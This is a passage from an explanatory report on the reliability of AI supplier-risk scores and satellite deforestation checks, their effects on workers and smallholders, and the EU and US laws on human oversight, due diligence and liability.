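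The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary, and a slight correction adjusts for small samples. A g of 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one.

People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27), the type of task closest to approving or rejecting a supplier. In over 95% of the systems, as in most sourcing tools, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

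The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one earlier study that used the same screen layout for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
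| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising when the AI is wrong. A former factory inspector might therefore improve on a supplier score that a newly hired buyer would make worse. A person checking for hidden forced labour with only the documents may, like the people judging hotel reviews, struggle to tell when the AI is wrong.

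The comparison with the better of the two is also somewhat harsh, because a company often doesn't know in advance whether its buyers or its software are better. And when the two are about equally good, one comes out ahead by chance in a given experiment, which makes the standard a little too high.

Later work agrees on the broad pattern but not on the details. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone,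 so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly.

The results on explanations conflict too. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one, people improved more when the AI explained itself. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a possible reason. They found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. With both explanations and this feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly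 worse (g = −0.31).

An explanation may persuade people to follow advice whether or not it is good, and feedback lets them learn to tell good advice from bad. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The typical experiment was also a single short session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

### What buyers get to find out

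Even after years of using a tool, buyers may know less about its mistakes than one would expect. Suppose the clothing company audits all 228 flagged suppliers and its auditors recognise every case of forced labour. The buyers then learn of all 196 false alarms. But eight of the 1,772 cleared suppliers are also violators. If reporters expose one of them, the buyers learn of only one of the eight mistaken clearances, and they may not find out for years.

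If buyers respond to the errors they can see, as the retailer's planners did, they will distrust the flags and trust the clearances. That would waste much of the tool's value, because the flags are still useful for choosing whom to audit. The planners could at least learn from sales figures when they had erred in either direction, but buyers have no equivalent for a factory that nobody inspects.

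Commercial targets have the same effect. City AM's *Procurement Teams Using AI Are 3x More Resilient to Market Shocks* reports that half of the respondents to a 2026 survey by Keelvar, a vendor of sourcing software, put cost savings among their top three priorities. If the jacket factory is two euros a jacket cheaper than the next bidder, a flag on it threatens a saving of 100,000 euros on the order. The buyer then has a reason to look for faults in the flag, and the factory's manager will be willing to help. The buyer has no such reason to question a low risk score, because it doesn't threaten the saving. Aschauer and colleagues cite research showing that people use advice more when it confirms what they already believe, and a buyer with a savings target probably wants to believe that the cheap factory is safe.

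Lack of time can also lead buyers to rely too much on recommendations. According to a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, AI tools that US agencies describe as advisory could come to drive contract awards, partly because the agencies have too few staff for tedious evaluation work. A company with three people to review 2,000 suppliers faces similar pressure.

Fear of blame, however, may lead a cautious buyer to drop a flagged factory even if the flag looks wrong, because approving it would leave a record of having ignored a warning. Whether buyers rely too much or too little on flags probably depends on whether their employer punishes lost savings or scandals more. Clearances create no such conflict, since accepting one saves time, keeps the order on schedule and leaves a document on file, while challenging it means extra work that will almost always find nothing. Over-reliance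 on clearances therefore seems the more likely failure, although this is an inference from incentives and from other fields.

To test this, a company would have to audit suppliers its software had cleared, and a small sample could easily mislead it. If the clothing company audited 100 of its 1,772 cleared suppliers at random and caught every violation at those 100, it would still have about a 63% chance of finding none of the eight violators.

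## What happens to suppliers and workers when a company acts on a wrong score?

A supplier wrongly flagged for abuse may lose orders if the company acts on the score, and its workers may lose their jobs. If the company acts on a score that wrongly clears a supplier, the abuse continues and the company has a record of having checked for it.

No published case seems to establish that a company approved or dropped a supplier because of a wrong software recommendation. Many such cases could go unreported, since buyers rarely have to explain publicly why they stopped ordering, and a factory that never saw its score can't dispute it. The "good" rating that NomoGaia says one platform gave Hoshine comes close, but nobody has shown that a buyer relied on it. Most of the evidence on consequences therefore comes from decisions people made without software. The main exception is satellite screening of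 farms, where researchers have measured the errors of an automated check.

### Lost orders and false assurance

Suppose the jacket factory employs 300 people, and the order for 50,000 jackets would fill 40% of its year. If the clothing company drops the factory over a false alarm and no other customer takes its place, about 120 people have no work, and they may not get severance pay. Mark Anner, a labour scholar at Penn State, surveyed Bangladeshi garment suppliers in March 2020, when buyers were cancelling orders because of the pandemic. In *Abandoned?* (2020) he reported that most dismissed workers did not receive the severance they were owed.

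If five of a factory's customers use the same scoring vendor, all five see the same false alarm in the same week. The factory could then lose several customers at once, which should do more damage than losing one. Five separate auditors would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

The best-known false clearance in the clothing industry came from human inspectors. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi was certified under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions. About three weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Any buyer who relied on the certificate had a reason not to check those exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that doesn't excuse the barred windows and locked exits. The main customer, the German discount chain KiK, eventually agreed to pay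 more than $5 million in compensation. In 2019, a German court dismissed a lawsuit by survivors and relatives because they had sued too late.

### How a forest map checks a farm

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if the land used to produce them has not lost forest to farming since 31 December 2020 and the producer obeyed local law. The company that first puts the goods on the EU market must collect the coordinates of the plots they came from and file a due diligence statement. Companies further down the chain no longer have to file their own statements.

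The EU has postponed its deforestation rules twice. They are now due to apply from 30 December 2026 for large and medium companies and 30 June 2027 for micro and small ones, though some small timber firms fall under the earlier date, according to National Law Review's *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) proposed no further change to the main legal text, and at the end of October the December date still stood, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). Enforcement may start unevenly. The Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reports that the Commission has opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name or notify the authorities meant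 to carry out checks.

A typical satellite check of a coffee farm works like this:

1. The farmer or cooperative supplies the plot's location. A single point is enough for plots of up to four hectares, and larger ones need an outline.
2. Software lays the plot over a map of the world's forests at the end of 2020.
3. If the map shows no forest there, the plot passes, since there was no forest to clear.
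4. If the map shows forest, the software flags the plot, because land that was forest in 2020 and grows coffee now looks like land that someone has cleared.

The check can raise an alarm without any evidence that a tree has fallen, because it depends entirely on whether the map was accurate for 2020.

Under the regulation, a forest is an area of more than half a hectare with trees over 5 metres tall that cover more than 10% of the ground. Land in agricultural use doesn't count as forest. Many farmers grow coffee and cocoa under taller shade trees, so their land is legally farmland but looks like forest from above.

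The Commission's research centre has built a map for this purpose, and *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version. The researchers first combined existing maps of tree cover to find everywhere that might be forest. They then removed trees that were too short or that stood on farmland, in towns or on land deforested before the cutoff. Finally, they corrected visible faults and applied the half-hectare minimum.

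Two of these choices make the map more likely to miss small, shaded farms. To find shaded crops, the researchers looked for places suited to agroforestry (growing crops among trees) where satellites had also recorded a past loss or disturbance of trees. A farm whose shade trees have been left alone for forty years may therefore be harder to recognise than one where some were cut down. The map also classifies any gap of less than half a hectare inside a larger forest as forest, so it can mislabel a tiny coffee plot surrounded by trees even if the plot was correctly identified from satellite data.

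### How often the maps are wrong

Bourgoin and colleagues compared their map with experts' readings of more than 21,000 sample locations. About 18% of the area mapped as forest was something else, and the map missed about 8% of real forest. The 18% includes the Amazon, Siberia and other places where nobody submits a coffee plot, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms for farmers. A closer measure is the share of sampled agricultural trees that the map showed as forest, about 20%, though this mixes shaded coffee with olive groves and oil palms, which are easier to recognise.

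Errors are much more common in some coffee regions. Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025) reports early results from Melvin Lippe of Germany's Thünen Institute, whose team looked at 600 Mexican coffee plots of one to five hectares. Based on the available maps, three-quarters appeared to break the rules, although many of the plots had been there for decades. The article doesn't include the number of flagged plots the team had confirmed as old, so the exact false alarm rate is unknown. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *New mapping system ends farm mislabeling, protecting coffee and cacao trade* found that the EU map published in 2025 showed more than half of the coffee zones in Colombia, China, Guatemala and Mexico as forest. The Alliance was promoting better maps of its own, but *Avoiding Access Inequity Due to Classification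 Errors in Zero-deforestation Value Chains* (Gallemore, Berecha and colleagues, 2025) also found high error rates for shaded coffee in parts of Ethiopia and Tanzania, using five other land cover datasets.

The EU's forest map is improving. In *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) used sample points to show that the map's error rate for tree crops in South America fell from 43% in its first version to 10% in its second. In a comparison of whole maps, the second version still showed forest on 3.27 million hectares that they had mapped as tree crops, about 30% of their estimated total. Some of that difference must come from mistakes in their own map. Between the two versions, the area of disagreement roughly halved in Brazil and Chile but fell by only 12% in Colombia, where many coffee farms are small and shaded.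 A third version of the EU map is more accurate still, according to Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison*.

Sharper images make cocoa mapping more accurate. Orlowski, Sabo and colleagues (2026), in *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?*, tested several ways of finding cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire against 2,821 reference points. A model using images with half-metre pixels had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for one using free images with ten-metre pixels. A third model scored 0.86 using another AI system's compact summary of a year of the same kind of free images. The sharp images are expensive and cover only some areas. They also mainly show the top of the canopy, so dense shade can still hide the cocoa.

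A buyer can also choose a more accurate map. National cocoa maps in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire were more accurate than global ones in a test described in ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire’s cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025). The regulation doesn't prescribe a map, and the EU's own is neither compulsory nor legally binding. But Lippe points out that an importer and the authority that checks it may use different maps and reach opposite conclusions about the same farm.

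### What a flag means for a small farmer

An importer can clear a wrongly flagged plot by sending someone to look at it or by finding records that show the farm existed before 2021. But checking a two-hectare farm can take as long as checking a 500-hectare estate and secures far less coffee.

Cooperatives usually mix their members' beans, so one wrongly flagged farm can affect a whole lot. Suppose a map wrongly shows forest on one farm in ten, and a cooperative fills each lot with beans from 20 farms. If the errors are independent, only 12% of lots will contain no flagged farm. In practice the errors cluster where shade farming is common, so some cooperatives will have nearly all their farms flagged while others have almost none. The EU's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation free products* (2026) rules out mixing compliant goods with goods of unknown origin, so the importer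 can't simply accept a lot that includes flagged farms. Nor can it rely on a certificate alone, because it remains responsible for its own checks.

Lippe fears that large companies will avoid smallholders altogether, an outcome he calls "perverse". It would punish farmers for keeping the trees. This is still a prediction, because the rules don't apply yet and none of these studies followed farmers who had lost a buyer. Small farms may also be able to stay in the market, since the Commission reports that Honduras has already shipped fully traceable coffee to the EU through a system that includes them.

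Dropping the satellite checks would let more deforestation go undetected, because nobody could visit every farm. The seven commodities accounted for more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020, according to research the Commission cites. Errors in the maps also produce false clearances. If someone fells a patch of forest that the map had missed and plants cocoa there, the software finds no forest recorded there in 2020 and passes the plot.

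### When buyers leave a whole region

The regulation also grades countries as low, standard or high risk, and importers have less to do when they buy from low-risk ones. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Implementation of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) includes a question on how to stop companies from avoiding high-risk countries. An earlier American law shows why such avoidance is a concern, although it involved no algorithm.

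Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, required US-listed companies to report whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, because these minerals financed armed groups in eastern Congo. Companies could still buy there, but proving that a particular sack of ore hadn't financed armed groups was difficult and buying elsewhere was easy, so many buyers left. Laura Seay's *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* (2012) described a de facto ban on Congolese exports that had put between tens of thousands and 2 million miners out of work. The width of that range shows how little anyone knew about miners' incomes.

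In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. Their most cautious estimate was that infant mortality near the mines rose from 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births. They found some evidence that mothers who had lost income used less health care for their babies.

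The law doesn't seem to have brought peace in its first years either. In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law, and that fighting shifted towards gold mines, where the trade was harder to control. A group that can tax a working tin mine has some reason to leave the miners alone, but loses it when the mine stops selling. In *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt used data for a longer period and also found more violence around gold mines.

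These results are disputed. Congo's president suspended small-scale mining in the same provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and a new rebellion broke out in 2012, so the effect of the American law is hard to isolate. Dirk-Jan Koch and Sara Kinsbergen argued in *Exaggerating unintended effects?* (2018) that critics had overstated the harm. Supporters of the law, such as the campaign group Enough Project, say that armed groups later lost their hold on many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. There is fairly strong evidence that the buyers' sudden departure hurt mining families in the early years, but much weaker evidence on the exact size of the harm and on the long-run effects.

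A country score can have the same effect as the conflict label. If a tool adds 0.21 to the score of every factory in a country and buyers move their orders to other countries, careful factories lose customers along with abusive ones.

### Leave, or stay and put it right?

Even when a warning is correct, dropping the supplier can hurt the people the buyer wants to protect. In the early 1990s, a bill in the US Senate threatened to ban imports made with child labour. It never passed, but Bangladeshi clothing factories dismissed an estimated 50,000 children. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997* reported that many of them ended up in more dangerous, lower-paid work, such as crushing stones. A later agreement between the industry, UNICEF and the ILO moved children from factories into schools and paid their families a small stipend.

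The case for staying is that a customer has influence only while it still buys from a supplier. If the clothing company finds that the jacket factory's workers owe money to recruiters, it can insist that the factory repay them and can help with the cost. If it leaves, the workers still owe the money, and the next customer may not ask about it.

The argument for leaving is that a buyer who never leaves can't credibly threaten to. A factory can promise improvements for years while the abuse continues and the buyer benefits from the low price. Staying also takes orders away from competitors who treat their workers properly. A buyer should therefore tell the factory what has to change and by when, and leave if the factory doesn't make a serious effort. A buyer who leaves can still give notice, pay for finished goods and make sure workers get their severance.

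State-imposed forced labour is different because the supplier can't fix it. A factory manager in Xinjiang can't refuse workers whom the government sends, and the workers can't safely tell an auditor that they had no choice. In 2020 several auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, said they would no longer inspect labour conditions in the region. A buyer that can neither find out what is happening nor change it is right to leave, because staying only helps pay for the abuse.

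Companies that stop buying from a country need not stay away permanently. More than 300 companies pledged not to use Uzbek cotton while Uzbekistan's government was forcing citizens to pick it. The Cotton Campaign, the coalition behind the pledge, ended it in March 2022, after independent monitors found no systematic state-imposed forced labour in the previous harvest. The boycott was not the only cause of the change, since a new president had also begun wider reforms, but the government knew what it had to do to win the buyers back.

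### Can a supplier see or challenge its score?

A supplier often can't correct a wrong score. With a screening product like IQ Plus, a factory may have a score for years without knowing it. Suppliers have a better chance with products they take part in, such as EcoVadis's full ratings or Prewave, but uploading a certificate may not remove a false news report.

Correcting an error with one buyer may not be enough. Suppose the jacket factory's manager convinces the clothing company that a news alert was about another firm. The company can ignore the alert, but the vendor's four other customers will still see it unless the vendor corrects its record. The factory has no contract with the vendor and may not even know its name. A buyer is in a much better position to demand a correction. It could also promise in its supplier contracts to disclose any score that counts against a supplier and give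 the supplier time to reply before acting on it.

Farmers face a similar problem with forest maps. The EU's mapmakers accept comments from users and have used them to improve later versions, but a farmer with a harvest to sell can't wait for the next version. The mapmakers also can't insert a better national map, because their method uses only datasets with global scope.

Old satellite pictures may not settle a dispute either. A shaded coffee farm probably looked the same in 2015 as it does today, which suggests that nobody has felled the trees, but someone could still have planted the coffee under existing forest after 2020. Meine van Noordwijk of the research organisation World Agroforestry therefore recommends plot visits and land registration records as additional evidence, according to Mongabay. Because the EU map isn't binding, importers can accept such evidence, but they don't have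 to keep buying from a farmer who provides it.

Gallemore and colleagues suggest paying smallholders and cooperatives to help build regional maps for each crop, as a public good. Farmers could then correct the data before a buyer used it. One good local map could also clear thousands of farms at once, whereas with individual appeals each farmer would have to prove the same thing to every buyer.

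## What does the law require of the people in charge?

Suppliers can rarely challenge a score themselves, so they depend largely on what the law requires of the companies that use it. The detailed rules on human oversight in the EU's AI Act don't apply to most supplier scoring. Laws on due diligence and forced labour do apply, and they hold the company responsible for its own conduct, whatever its software recommended.

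### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about how the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

1. understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
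2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse that output;
5. stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the separate duties of the deployer, the company that uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

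If these rules covered the jacket factory's score, a junior buyer who needed a director's permission to overrule it would lack the required authority. A buyer with 1,772 cleared files and no time to open them would lack the required support. Six months of logs might not be enough, because abuse at a cleared factory can take years to discover.

Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises how the Act divides responsibility for the bias. Making overseers aware of it does too little about its causes in design and context. In sourcing, the buyer's employer controls much of that context, including workloads and savings targets. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a vendor could put a warning on every screen and a regulator would still struggle to show whether a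 buyer had taken it in.

### Is supplier scoring high-risk?

*Annex III* of the European Union's AI Act, which lists the high-risk uses of stand-alone systems, has no entry for scoring corporate suppliers, although some trade articles say that such scoring is high-risk. The closest entries concern recruiting and managing workers, and judging the creditworthiness of "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies.

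The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. An entry that refers to natural persons does not cover a system intended only to assess companies. The Commission's example is a tool that judges a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet. A tool that rates a factory's labour risk is even further from the uses listed.

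Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. Oddly, an agent that drops factories without asking anyone is not high-risk, while software that filters job applications can be, even if a recruiter reviews every application.

The answer could differ for software that scores people. A tool that rated individual sewing-machine operators by their speed or behaviour would probably fall under the entry on monitoring workers. An anonymous survey about conditions at the factory probably wouldn't, because it evaluates the employer. The European Commission's recruitment examples include software that checks job applicants' backgrounds and can label them low, medium or high risk, the same three labels that many supplier tools produce.

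The draft counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings. Yet in its own example, a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business doesn't evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. These two statements are hard to reconcile, which matters for supplier tools that also rate financial health. In any case, the use must still be on the list. No entry covers a satellite check of a coffee farmer's plot, for example, even though it concerns one person's livelihood.

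The Commission invited comments on the draft guidelines until 23 June 2026, and the final version may differ, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Some supplier scores, such as a simple index with fixed weights, may not count as AI, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the rules, lists late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments among the reasons.

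Every company that provides or deploys AI, including for supplier scoring, must already take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy". Companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy until the same regulation softened the wording. A company could comply by teaching its buyers what a false clearance is, but the law sets no standard for the buyers to reach.

### When the supplier is a person

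The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people, not companies. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision, if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. In the last two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

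The jacket factory can't use this right if it is a limited company, but a self-employed weaver can. This is true even if the weaver lives outside Europe, because the GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever the people whose data they use live. Losing a customer who provides most of the weaver's income would probably count as a significant effect. The buying company can't avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation, because European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

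In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a company that only produces scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that lenders made the decisions, but the court held that the agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores self-employed weavers could be making decisions about them, even though the buyer formally chooses the supplier. No court seems to have decided such a case.

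### Who has to show what

For corporate suppliers, the more important laws hold the buyer accountable for abuse in its supply chain, though they differ in who must prove what.

| Law | Applies from | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act | January 2023 | The company made appropriate efforts |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | July 2029 | The company took appropriate measures |
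| EU Forced Labour Regulation | December 2027 | The authorities must show that forced labour went into the product |
| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | June 2022 | The importer must show that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or that no forced labour went into them |

A score can help with the first two, because a company can use it to explain where it looked and why. It is much less useful for the other two, which concern how particular goods were made.

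### The EU due diligence directive

The EU cut back its due diligence directive before it took effect. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above 1.5 billion euros, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU.

These companies must first identify the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, using only reasonably available information. As a rule, they shouldn't send questionnaires at this stage. Risk screening with country and sector data suits this step well. They must then assess those areas in depth, which should produce accurate and reliable information about the nature, extent, causes, severity and likelihood of the harm. A score of 0.41 gives the clothing company a rough likelihood at most, without showing whether the factory's workers owe money to recruiters, or why.

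The amended text lists "digital solutions" among the resources companies may use to identify and assess harm. The resources must be "appropriate", but the provision sets no standard of accuracy for them.

Another change could make companies more dependent on software. They may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if they can't reasonably get it elsewhere. This spares small workshops many pointless forms, but a buyer might wrongly treat it as permission to use a sector average in place of the missing information.

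Companies must consult workers and other affected people when they identify harm, draw up action plans and design remedies. They no longer have to do so before suspending a supplier or choosing indicators to monitor. Eller and Duval point out that the original directive described effective engagement as allowing "genuine interaction and dialogue". An alert based on workers' social media posts hardly fits that description.

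The directive treats suspension as a last resort, after other measures have failed. A high score alone doesn't create a duty to suspend a supplier. The company must first consider whether leaving would do manifestly more harm than the problem, and if so, it need not suspend. If it does suspend, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. While an improvement plan has a reasonable chance of success, the company faces no penalty or liability merely for staying. That should reassure a cautious buyer who might otherwise drop a flagged factory to avoid blame. These safeguards probably won't help a factory whose customer simply places next season's order elsewhere.

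A false clearance isn't automatically a breach either, because the European Union accepts that a company can comply fully and still miss a harm. A supervisor would ask whether the company's measures were appropriate. If the clothing company had cleared the jacket factory based only on the factory's own unchecked answers, despite known risks in the country and sector, it might have trouble defending that decision. Each country must set the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, which is 60 million euros for a company with a turnover of 2 billion.

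Companies must reassess their measures at least every five years, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to suspect new risks. An alert from monitoring software could provide such grounds. A company that ignores alerts may therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never received any.

### The German act and blanket questionnaires

The German act has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany since 2024. It requires them to make an effort to prevent abuse, but not to guarantee that none occurs. Companies must analyse the risks at their direct suppliers every year. They must also examine an indirect supplier once they have "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation. The notes that accompanied the bill suggest that reports of poor conditions in the supplier's region, or the fact that it operates in a high-risk industry, can contribute to such knowledge.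 Buying a risk map could therefore oblige a company to examine more of its indirect suppliers.

BAFA, the enforcement agency, has warned that a company that questions all its suppliers regardless of risk is generally not acting appropriately. If the clothing company's software sent the same form to all 2,000 suppliers, the log of sent forms would be poor evidence of due diligence. A score that helped the company decide which suppliers to question would be better evidence, as long as it could explain the score.

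The act doesn't give companies specific rules for digital tools. Eller and Duval also read it as not requiring companies to consult affected people, although companies must give those people's interests due consideration. The act may become weaker. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the annual reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches. Directive 2026/470 also lets Germany narrow the act's scope to match the EU's.

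### Proving where the cotton came from

The EU Forced Labour Regulation will ban products made with forced labour from the EU market from 14 December 2027, whatever the size of the company that sells them. Before opening a full investigation, the authorities ask the company what it has done to find and prevent forced labour. A score could help the company explain its priorities. But if the authorities establish forced labour, the ban applies even if the score was low.

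The regulation relies on its own digital tools. Eller and Duval mention an information system for the authorities and a database of forced labour risks by product and country. The database resembles commercial screening data and has the same limits. Workers and unions can send evidence to the authorities, but the regulation adds no duty for companies to consult them.

The American law is stricter. US customs presumes that goods made even partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involve forced labour. An importer can try to show that its goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company. If they do, the importer needs "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour was involved.

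Customs guidance for cotton calls for documents that trace the whole chain from the bale to the finished product. If the clothing company shipped its jackets to the United States and customs stopped them, the company would need purchase orders, payment records and production records from each stage. A supplier score contains none of these, though a traceability map can at least show the company whom to ask for them.

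The US government's strategy for the law advises importers to engage with stakeholders as part of due diligence. But according to the strategy, credible audits and worker interviews are not possible in Xinjiang, because workers can't speak freely. So a phone survey that found no complaints there would be worthless as evidence.

### Guidance that has yet to arrive

By 26 July 2027, the European Commission must publish guidelines that refer to useful data sources and digital tools. The 2026 amendment moved this deadline from 26 January 2027. The directive asks only for references to tools that could help companies comply, so the guidelines could offer little more than a list. Eller and Duval found only two pieces of guidance from regulators or official helpdesks so far, both German. One is BAFA's paper on standards, audits and certificates, and the other is the practical guide by Streibelt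 and colleagues.

The EU's regulation on ESG ratings, which has applied since July 2026, may also cover some supplier scores. It requires rating providers to obtain authorisation and disclose their methods. But lawmakers wrote it mainly with investors in mind, and it exempts ratings that a client orders privately and doesn't distribute.

### Who pays when the score was wrong?

The company that buys the goods is the most likely defendant, but injured workers may find it hard to win. The 2026 amendment removed the EU-wide basis for suing companies over failures of due diligence. Liability now depends on national law, and if a company is liable under that law, victims must be able to get full compensation.

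The amendment also dropped a requirement that would have let victims rely on European liability rules when foreign law governed their claim. In the KiK case, a German court dismissed the claim because Pakistan's time limit had expired. The German act creates no right to damages for breaches of the duties it imposes, although victims can still bring claims on other legal grounds.

Under the directive, companies may still be liable even if they relied on industry schemes, contract clauses or independent verification. Nothing in the directive grants immunity to companies that use software. A company might argue that software is different because the liability provision doesn't mention digital solutions, but that argument looks weak.

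The vendor is harder to hold liable. Its contract is with the buyer and may limit what it owes if a score is wrong. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software. People can claim under them for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a factory cannot claim for lost orders. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

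Courts have given little specific guidance on how directors should oversee AI, according to Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026). He argues that rulings against companies over AI harms can help define what directors must do. For example, if courts held companies liable for using untested tools, a board would have good reason to ask whether anyone had tested the tool that scores its suppliers.

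### Is existing law enough?

Petrin thinks existing law can deal with most harms from AI, at least for now, because someone can usually trace them to a company's failure in designing, testing, choosing, deploying or supervising the system. In the clothing company's case, the failure might be choosing a tool that nobody had tested on forced labour, or setting the audit threshold too high.

Petrin sees two narrow gaps in liability, where nobody could have foreseen the harm despite reasonable care, and where an offence requires knowledge or intent that no person had. In Britain and Canada, a company's liability generally depends on wrongdoing by an individual. Suppose one employee knew that the tool did not account for recruitment debts, another knew that the jacket factory hired indebted migrants, and a third approved the order without knowing either fact. It might be impossible to show that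 any of them did wrong. Some American courts have instead combined the actions or knowledge of several employees and treated them as the company's own. Petrin prefers this approach, under which courts judge whether the company as a whole met a reasonable standard of care.

His argument is less convincing for sourcing than for AI in general. Many of his examples involve chatbots or cars that allegedly harmed someone directly. In sourcing, the factory harms workers directly, for example by holding their passports, while the software only scores the factory. A worker suing the buyer would have to show that it is responsible for what its supplier did. Such cases were already legally hard to win before any software was involved. In 2024 a US appeals court rejected claims against Apple, Tesla and other companies over child labour in Congolese cobalt mines, holding that buying cobalt through a global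 supply chain did not make them participants in a venture with the mines.

Eller and Duval want rules for the providers themselves. They call for standards for providers' methods and minimum requirements that would stop digital tools from replacing real consultation. They also want public money for tools run by unions and civil society, and more control for workers over the data they supply. They note that the EU has limited what large companies may demand from small suppliers but has held no similar debate about collecting data from workers.

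Rules for providers that require a particular method might lock in a poor measure, as Berg and colleagues warn about investor ratings, and the cost of compliance could favour the largest vendors. Rules on disclosure and record-keeping carry less of that risk. They would also make Petrin's approach work better, because a court can't judge whether the clothing company chose its tool carefully if nobody can reconstruct how the jacket factory got 0.41.

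The AI Act requires logs and instructions for high-risk systems, but extending those duties to supplier scoring would probably take new legislation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the annex's eight existing areas, and supplier scoring doesn't fit easily into any of them.

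## Which forms of human review catch errors?

Human review is most likely to catch a wrong supplier score when the reviewer has information the software lacked and is free to act on it. Suppose the jacket factory's manager lied on the questionnaire. A buyer who sees only the score of 0.41 and the answers behind it has almost no chance of discovering the lie, however carefully they read, but would have a much better chance after speaking to three of the factory's workers.

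Most evidence on which kinds of review catch errors comes from child protection, medicine, aviation and laboratory tasks, where researchers can more easily tell whether a decision was right.

### What a reviewer needs

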